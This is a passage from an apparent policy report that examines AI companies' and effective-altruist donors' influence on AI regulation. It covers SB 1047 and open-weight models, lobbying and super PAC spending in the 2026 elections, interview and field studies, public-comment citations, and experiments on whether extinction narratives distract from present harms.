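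Amodei said in December that he hadn't read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, the draft reveals little about his intentions, though it still shows what Anthropic's policy staff thought was worth asking for.

The quarrel also bears on the argument that donors with a stake in Anthropic make their grantees reluctant to criticise it. Encode, LawAI and Transformer, which all have links to the movement or its donors, attacked the company within days of the leak, and Anthropic filed to go public the following week. Groups protecting the share price would have kept quiet. Some others may have done so, and there would be no record of it, so the episode shows only that organisations in this network can criticise Anthropic when they disagree with it.

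### Open-weight models

The claim that these ties serve to hinder competitors is most convincing for open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. Anthropic can shut down Claude because it controls access to the model, but Meta can't shut down copies of Llama on other people's computers. Wiener said the shutdown duty in SB 1047 covered only models within the developer's control, but Andreessen Horowitz read the July text as covering every original model above the threshold. The firm also noted that modified copies of a covered model had no threshold of their own, which worried startups that build on open models.

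Meta complained that SB 1047 placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded, predicted that the bill would "increase reliance on proprietary systems". Both had an obvious interest, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had less at stake in the market for large models, also raised concerns, together with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla asked Newsom to consider the "serious harm" that the bill might do to open-source development.

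Wiener amended the bill for open-source developers, but the liability that Anthropic wanted would still have affected some developers more than others. Anthropic argued in July 2024 that developers should share responsibility for catastrophes that other people cause with their models, because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Such training works reasonably well when customers reach the model through the developer's servers, but much less well for open models, whose safeguards users can remove. So Anthropic asked legislators to weaken much of the bill but keep a form of liability that would be harder on Meta, which released open models, than on itself.

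If publishing a model's weights makes a catastrophe more likely, a law that assigns liability according to risk ought to cost open developers more. The disagreement is then about how much danger open models add, and people can reach different answers without any commercial motive.

Foreign competition also limits what an American company could gain from such rules. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if SB 1047 passed. Newsom vetoed the bill and Chinese models took the lead anyway, so regulation can't have been the main cause.

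SB 53 avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require a shutdown switch, and an open developer can publish a safety plan and report incidents as easily as anyone else. That may be why Meta accepted it after opposing SB 1047.

Anthropic's draft could bring back some of the difficulties. A court can order Anthropic to suspend Claude but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The threshold counts the computing power used for the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, so a small company that adapts a large open model might count as a "frontier developer". Training a model with 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million at 2023 prices. If prices have halved every two years since, it now costs about $5 million, which many startups can afford. The $500 million revenue test would then be almost the only thing protecting them.

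## Lobbying and election spending

U.S. law requires companies and political committees to report much of the money they spend to influence those bills. Large technology companies spend far more on lobbying than any AI safety group does. In the 2026 elections, though, OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive gave money to opposing campaigns.

### What the filings include and omit

A company that lobbies Congress or federal agencies reports every quarter how much it spent and which broad issues its lobbyists raised, but it doesn't have to divide the money among those issues. Nobody outside Meta, for example, can tell how much of its total went to lobbying on AI and how much to taxes or children's privacy. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than a quarter of federal lobbyists in 2025 worked on AI, but those lobbyists also worked on many other subjects. Federal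 reports also leave out lobbying of the state legislatures in California and New York, which wrote the strictest laws on frontier models.

Totals based on the same lobbying filings can differ. According to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a company's own figure should already include the fees it pays to outside lobbying firms, so adding the firms' reports counts that money twice. Double counting may explain why POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* implies about $6.1 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, while the figures from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, add up to $4.4 million.

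A separate regulator, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), oversees election spending. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. They must tell the FEC who gave them money and which candidates they spent money on. Advocacy non-profits generally don't have to name their donors, even when closely tied to a super PAC.

Leading the Future, the biggest AI network, told the news site NOTUS that it and its affiliates, including non-profits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the filings behind Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) show $50.8 million. The other $74 million presumably went to the non-profits or consisted of pledges. The network has also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an investigation by The Intercept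 that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules, because the public can see which company got the money but not who ended up with it.

Grants to think tanks and fellowships don't appear in lobbying or election filings. Good Ventures paid $40.2 million to three policy organisations in the year to June 2023, about 13 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025. A comparison based only on lobbying therefore greatly understates the influence of effective altruist donors. Companies also pay for policy work outside the lobbying register, as Microsoft and OpenAI did when they funded the AI fellows in the Senate, but there is no public total for these payments.

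### Lobbying in Washington

Federal lobbying in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 24.2 | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Amazon | 17.6 | 17.9 | – |
| Google (Alphabet) | 12.1 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 9.5 | under 16 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | about 0.6 | almost 5 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | about 1.8 | almost 3 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | about 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The 2024 figures for the four largest companies come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). For 2025, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives the totals for Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, and reports that no company in any industry spent more than Meta. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* covers OpenAI and Anthropic, and Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* covers Nvidia. The approximate 2024 figures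 are the 2025 totals divided by the growth rates these articles report. The upper limit on Microsoft's 2025 spending is the $71 million that Issue One counted for eight companies, minus the five known totals. The 2026 column mainly uses Issue One's quarterly counts, which leave out Amazon.

Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later, according to Fortune (2026). In the following quarter, its lobbyists focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more on lobbying in the third quarter than a year earlier. Meta still spent the most of the large technology companies, at $5.9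 million, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

Meta spent more than eight times as much on lobbying as Anthropic in 2025, which weakens the claim that Anthropic has bought control of AI policy. But Meta lobbies on many subjects, and a company focused mostly on one can have serious influence on it with a much smaller total budget. If Meta devoted a tenth of its 2025 budget to rules for frontier models, that would be $2.6 million, less than Anthropic's whole budget.

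In the lobbying register, the groups closest to an effective altruist lobby are those that lobby on catastrophic risk, and most of them are very small. The Center for AI Policy, which had three lobbyists, reported $531,720 in eight filings from 2024 onwards, according to Legis1. Longterm Wiki lists a lobbying total of $2.1 million for a larger group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. If that total covers a single year, it is close to OpenAI's annual lobbying spending.

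In an article on military AI, Truthout found that groups working on AI risk and on civil rights usually report lobbying sums in the low six figures or less, while a large defence or technology firm may report millions. This matters for the claim that concern about extinction distracts regulators from discrimination. Supporters of anti-discrimination laws face much richer opponents, but those in the lobbying register are companies, and groups worried about extinction report about as little spending as civil rights groups do.

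### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. OpenAI itself is not among the main donors that NOTUS lists, though its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, took part in talks before the launch. The network supports Democrats through the committee Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Leading the Future moved $10 million to each in the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so adding the three committees' receipts would count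 $20 million twice.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First Action to oppose it. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First Action is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. As of April 2026, Anthropic was its only disclosed donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Three super PACs work alongside it: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which supports both.

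Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said it made the first gift because of the risks that people will misuse AI models and that models will act outside their users' control. When it announced the second, Anthropic (2026) said both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The company wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models and wanted tighter controls on exports of advanced chips.

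Even if Public First Action followed the restriction on Anthropic's gifts exactly, the gifts could free up other money for elections. Suppose the group needs $20 million for policy work and has raised $20 million that it can spend however it likes. If Anthropic pays for the policy work, the group can spend all of the other money on elections.

Dario Amodei's own $1 million gift to the Public First super PAC in May had no such restriction. The committee may spend it for or against candidates, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The Brockmans gave $25 million to the other side.

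Public First Action is not simply an arm of Anthropic. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic had given at most 40% of the total by late July. Most of the other donors are unknown, which is a good reason for suspicion, but they include employees of OpenAI and Google, according to a July news analysis republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Those employees would be paying to hurt their own companies if the network's purpose were to help Anthropic against its rivals.

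The network's politics don't match Anthropic's exactly either. It ran advertisements praising Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, for his apparent opposition to a federal override of state AI laws, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The bill Anthropic was showing to Congress in October would have overridden three such laws.

### The races they fought

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from FEC records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district who had co-written the RAISE Act in the state legislature. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against him. Public First's committees spent about $13 million for him by Sledge's count, or about $15 million by Sataua's.

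Bores lost in June, but Leading the Future gained little, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate, and told Axios he thought its leaders knew they hadn't caused the defeat (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin had good reason to want that to be true. The result is at least as embarrassing for the safety side, which spent more and lost. That side was also stronger in election spending than the lobbying totals might suggest. Its groups had spent nearly $28 million on 2026 elections by late June, against $22 million from Leading the Future and its allies, according to figures from Transformer in Fortune (2026).

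Both networks spent much less in the general election. By late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge's sources thought the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. These are the main contested races, with the New York primary for comparison:

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
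| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | $13 million to $15 million for Bores | Micah Lasher won |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), including money from a committee that promotes data centres | – | Annie Andrews (D) won |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 to $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded to Sam Forstag (D) |
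| North Carolina 1st | $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | – | Buckhout conceded to Don Davis (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Buckhout's primary victory in March was one of the early successes behind the Axios headline *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). She, Graham, Flint and Singer all lost in November, probably more because of their party than because of AI, since Democrats did well across the country. In South Carolina the AI money may have hurt, since Andrews used it to attack her opponent as "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

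By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, two had yet to vote and one had lost. Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) explains why such records are misleading, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods Leading the Future copied. Fairshake supported winners in about 92% of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money went to candidates who lost. A committee can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway.

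### Rival campaigns and interested accusers

This spending is strong evidence against a single plan by the whole industry. In 2023 LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together of trying to capture regulation. Three years later, OpenAI's president was paying to elect opponents of the kind of rules that Anthropic was paying another group to promote. The two networks spent $21 million fighting over one House seat, which companies carrying out a shared plan would be unlikely to do. Their policy difference may still be narrower than the advertising suggests, according to the analysis on Lieu's site, and both networks supported the Oklahoma Republican Kevin Hern.

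This evidence does not rule out Sacks's accusation, which he made against Anthropic alone. If Anthropic wanted rules that hurt its competitors, we would expect the competitors to oppose them. Andreessen Horowitz fits that account well because it invests in startups. Brockman fits it badly, since rules that shut out small companies should help OpenAI about as much as they help Anthropic. His gift makes more sense if he expected the rules to cost OpenAI more than they would bring in, or if he disagreed with them.

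The campaigns also show how much money some accusers have at stake. Andreessen wrote about bootleggers in 2023 and has since spent $25 million trying to elect people who share his view of regulation. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports that the two men who run Leading the Future told the *Wall Street Journal* that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down. They raise money by describing their opponents this way. None of this makes the accusation false, and we can check much of the accusation against the text of bills. But the number of prominent people repeating it is very weak evidence that it is true, since several of them belong to the same campaign.

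Safety advocates exaggerate as well. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He said this three months after Anthropic's donations to Public First Action reached $40 million.

In June two Democratic operatives formed a smaller committee, the Guardrails Alliance, to oppose Leading the Future. Its backers include union members and AI safety researchers. If fear of catastrophe distracted people from concern about jobs, we might expect these two groups to compete for attention rather than work together. But having the same well-funded opponent could be enough to unite them.

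Election results are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because a super PAC can influence legislators it spends nothing on. White thinks much of the crypto committees' power in Congress came from members' fear of them. A state legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might quietly drop an AI bill, and no filing would record it. The spending could also backfire. Bores told Sledge that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and in Utah Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after months of attacking AI money. Votes in the new Congress will be better evidence. If members whom Leading the Future supported vote to override state laws more often than members who started with similar views but got no support, the money may have worked.

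## Interviews, field studies and public comments

Lobbying reports record what a company spent, but not what its lobbyists told lawmakers. To help fill this gap, researchers have interviewed policy experts, studied the AI safety field as a community, and read public comments submitted to regulators. These methods are good for learning how people try to influence policy, but provide much weaker evidence of whether they succeed.

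### What policy experts said about companies

In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei held 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, which Wei wrote with Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. One was a group interview, so Wei spoke to slightly more than 17 people.

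The team found interviewees through relevant institutions, published lists of AI policy experts, Google searches and referrals from people they knew. They deliberately invited experts with different views, but did not contact anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

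| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials discuss, and in what terms | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status: officials defer to technical experts or admired executives | 7 |
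| Media capture: influencing journalists or what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction, such as stalling a standards committee | 1 |
| Information overload | 1 |

The top row supports the distraction version of the claim less strongly than it appears to, because the interviewees' examples were quite different from those that critics of effective altruism give. None of the article's examples involves a company warning of extinction. Interviewees described companies warning that regulation would let China win, or that it would damage open-source software and the economy. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treated demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, while police, military and surveillance uses went ignored. In that example, a company uses one present harm to draw attention away from others.

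The interviews give even less support to the claim that these ties serve to hinder competitors. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. One of the three, a think tank executive, doubted that this was a goal yet, because AI developers' products were not yet commercially successful. That reason no longer holds. An economist thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, which still seems right for frontier models but not for startups that adapt open models. But a former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to match it.

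Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had.

The same former staffer made a point closer to the accusation against effective altruists. Companies can back researchers whose sincere "ideological commitments" already suit them, the staffer said, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their mind. The remark was about academics, but it would apply equally to a think tank that fears AI. The staffer also thought that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme regulation less likely. If that is true of Horizon's fellows, they may have moderated the bills they worked on, whatever they believed when they arrived. This is one person's impression, though the person had worked in Congress.

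The counts in the table measure what people thought was important after reading a list of possibilities. Interviewees may also agree because they have read the same articles. For example, two of them independently raised the case of Cédric O and Mistral, which the press had covered. Even if the 17 interviews had been a random sample, with three out of 17 the true share among all such experts could be anywhere from about 4% to 43%.

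The study also comes from inside the network that critics accuse. Wei was a fellow at RAND and a member of Harvard Law School, and the other three were at Harvard. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center carried out the work with gifts from unnamed "RAND supporters". Good Ventures had paid RAND $10.5 million in the year to June 2023, so some of the gifts may have come from Good Ventures. The people thanked for advice include Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute.

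The paper discloses these affiliations, and its findings may well be right. The interviewers asked only about industry, which is a bigger problem for anyone investigating effective altruism. The paper acknowledges that other special interests can influence policy in different ways, but the interviewers did not ask whether a foundation had done so.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the interview study, uses news articles published around large international AI events instead of interviews. It identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture, and the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage probably captures what companies do in public but misses private meetings, so the paper and the interview study complement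 each other. Neither investigates whether donors to AI safety help the companies.

### How the AI safety field grew

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed, Jaźwińska and three colleagues (2024) argue that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have formed a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examined this community's web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

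One account describes an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence* and follows debates about the future of humanity on online forums. The student chooses a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Recruitment and research support each other, because the papers give newcomers something to work on and the newcomers write more papers. As members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, the community gains a lasting voice in debates about AI without anyone having to coordinate it.

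Money sped up this growth. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Ahmed said the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was giving large sums to these causes. Some grants paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching to do research. Ahmed said these professors saw the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. Ahmed had asked the co-authors what the study would be worth if the community had dissolved by 2023, but the community kept growing even after FTX collapsed.

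Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the community mixes moral convictions with claims of fact, and that outsiders need to understand this before they can evaluate the claims. Ahmed has since gone further, saying in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that governments should turn to experts on AI's social effects "equally, if not first, over technical experts". She also says that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from the safety field, which could mislead readers about what most experts think.

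Whether a fifth is too many depends on the comparison group. It is probably far above the share of AI researchers who work on safety, but the survey that Scott Alexander cites suggests that many more researchers worry about safety than work on it.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so they can't show that safety researchers are unusually insular. Most academic fields have career advice, prizes and favourite journals. Their own article appeared in a special issue on AI and power, edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Burrell found papers by asking colleagues, and according to her, the contributors then reviewed one another's work. The editors said that some of the papers had struggled to get past reviewers elsewhere. That is a good reason for the arrangement, but safety researchers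 could give a similar one for posting on their own forums.

Metcalf made the distraction claim directly in the same interview. He said that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked, "How much oxygen is that taking up?" That is close to what Good Ventures paid Horizon in the year to June 2023, but most of Horizon's fellows never worked for a member of Congress.

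Émile Torres, another contributor, spent ten years in the movement before becoming one of its strongest critics. Torres argues that the profit motive is at most half of the reason the leading AI companies exist, and that their founders were also pursuing a utopian or apocalyptic vision of superintelligence. If so, the usual accusation that the ideas serve the companies gets the relationship backwards, because the companies exist at least as much to advance the ideas.

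Four senators published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, sees the AI safety community's influence in the roadmap's section on guarding against risks, but notes that the roadmap made headlines for its focus on innovation. Three of the four senators had hosted Horizon fellows. If those fellows were there to fix the Senate's attention on catastrophe, the roadmap fell short of that aim.

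Some people close to the field have accepted part of the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual world, but may have lost some of its strengths too.

### What people tell regulators

When a federal agency plans a rule or wants information, it usually invites written comments from the public. Some scholars fear that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, issued by ten agencies.

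The study began with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664. Most of the comments it removed were less than two pages long, and individuals had written about 80% of those short comments. It also removed mass campaigns, including near-identical letters from people in the entertainment industry who said that AI trained on their work was threatening their jobs. These exclusions make sense in a study of citations, but they make the corpus a poor guide to which harms the public complained about.

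AI models extracted the citations and helped sort the commenters into six types, with human checks. The multiples below compare comments of the same length. A typical company comment had about four citations.

| Type of commenter | All citations, relative to companies | Research articles, relative to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
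| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Companies mostly cited websites and did not overwhelm regulators with research. Trade associations relied more on laws and government documents. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal case.

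Over half of the organisations cited their own material at least once. Of these, 38 accounted for 55% of all such citations: 13 civil society organisations, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. When companies cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 38.5% for universities. Only 117 company citations were of this kind, and the paper presents the difference as a question for later research.

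Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen an official's choices, and companies "issue advocates", who narrow them. Their data can't really support those labels. A group can cite forty papers that all support the same conclusion, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their sources.

The larger difficulty in testing the claims about effective altruism is that the study sorts commenters by type of organisation and ignores who funds them. A think tank funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, one funded mainly by Meta and a civil rights group could all count as civil society. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology would presumably count as a university, because the method classifies a centre by its parent institution. The study also doesn't record whether a comment was about extinction or discrimination. Adding each commenter's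 funders and each comment's subject to the data on the same 2,664 comments would give a much better test of whether donors' money correlates with attention to catastrophe.

Even that would not show that anyone in government changed a decision. Many of the requests in the corpus have not led to a regulation. Tran and colleagues also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often mention a comment to protect the rule in court, so an official who quotes RAND or Anthropic may be explaining why the agency didn't follow their advice.

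### Undisclosed interests among the sceptics

Critics of effective altruism often ask who pays the people warning about AI, and the same question applies to people who want governments to wait. In 2024, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that the article did not disclose five of the researchers' ties to for-profit companies. The five included Meta's vice-president of AI research and co-founders of World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl.

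One of the five was Ion Stoica of Databricks, who had warned against SB 1047. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views. It didn't specify which authors or companies, so officials reading it would learn that conflicts of interest might exist but not how to allow for them.

This doesn't show that the five argued in bad faith, or that the other 12 were wrong to agree with them. Academics who start companies may sincerely dislike early regulation, just as a RAND researcher may sincerely fear a pandemic. But unlike Wei's article, which mentions RAND, the call for evidence didn't mention Meta.

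Casper and his co-authors are also insiders. All three had written a 2024 paper on AI audits with Wei, Ezell and Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Wei and colleagues thank Casper for feedback. These ties matter less than they would in a study based on private interviews, because readers can check public facts such as who founded Databricks.

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they object that companies control much of it, so a government that waits for proof may wait a long time. They would start with rules that make companies disclose more. They also show that opponents of regulation demand proof of present harms as well as future ones. Newsom asked for empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, and Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser at Stanford, dismissed concern about AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem".

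## Experiments and measures of attention

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested part of the distraction claim directly, by checking whether reading about extinction risks from AI makes people worry less about the harm AI already does. They found no consistent evidence that it does. But they studied individual readers, and the claim is about governments. The evidence on governments consists mostly of counts of hearings, laws and articles, which were not designed to test the claim.

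### The headline experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

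Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's harms to society today, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone.

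Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the average change among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, three or four would look significant by chance.

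| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Present harms are likely | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms have a large impact | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

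The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it, while worry about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to ignore. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check such results, and the fall did not reappear. The published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for that rating in the third experiment, which is consistent with a small fall but not one of 0.42. However, the third experiment was an American replication with no British participants, so it would have missed a fall that came mainly from the British half of the second sample. This matters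 because the British government turned more sharply towards existential risk than any other.

The design also makes distraction hard to detect. The control group read nothing, so the experiments measure the effect of adding a story about extinction to what someone reads. In a newspaper, that story may replace one about biased hiring software. Rating scales have a similar problem, because a participant can give both dangers a nine without choosing between them. The earlier experiments also asked people to rank impacts, which is closer to a real choice, but Hoes and Gilardi judge the distraction claim by the ratings. An easy improvement would be to ask participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among the harms.

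According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily paying less attention to current ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further. It treats the experiments as having settled the matter and concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion holds for the average reader's worries in the minutes after reading five headlines, at least in the United States.

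Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raise concern. If they are right, a movement that wants public support for AI regulation would hurt its own cause by pushing these present harms aside.

### From a reader to a government

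A reader can worry about two things at once without neglecting either, but a legislature has limited hearings, staff and money. A senator's only AI specialist can't spend March on a bill about biological weapons and also draft one about tenant screening. Officials also hear the same warning many times over several years, often from people they know, which is very different from reading five headlines once.

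In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argue that speculative risks have already drawn policymakers' attention away from documented ones. In their account, famous scientists and executives warned of extinction in 2023, newspapers amplified the warning, and it then dominated the British safety summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, in which seven rich democracies discussed common rules for advanced AI. Both treated safety largely as a technical matter. The communities that AI harms most had little part in these decisions, so few participants would have raised those harms. They call the resulting difference in attention a "visibility gap".

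Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 academic papers to show what governments were missing. They sorted the harms to individuals, society or the natural world into 14 categories, including discriminatory output, privacy violations and the exploitation of workers and natural resources. The review is good evidence that researchers had documented many harms by 2023. It is much weaker evidence that talk of extinction kept those harms off the agenda, because the team counted papers, not agenda items, and the newest paper dates from October 2023, before the summit.

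The summit's programme supports the claim that regulators were being distracted. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about misuse, sudden advances and loss of control, and only one was about effects on society. But a government can focus one meeting on certain risks without neglecting others. The House of Lords also called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

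*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review mainly about people's habit of treating AI systems as human, discusses both pieces of research. It concludes that the Zurich experiments count against "a simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" but don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. That seems right. The two pieces of research don't contradict each other, since voters could go on worrying about discrimination while their government stopped working on it.

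### Hearings

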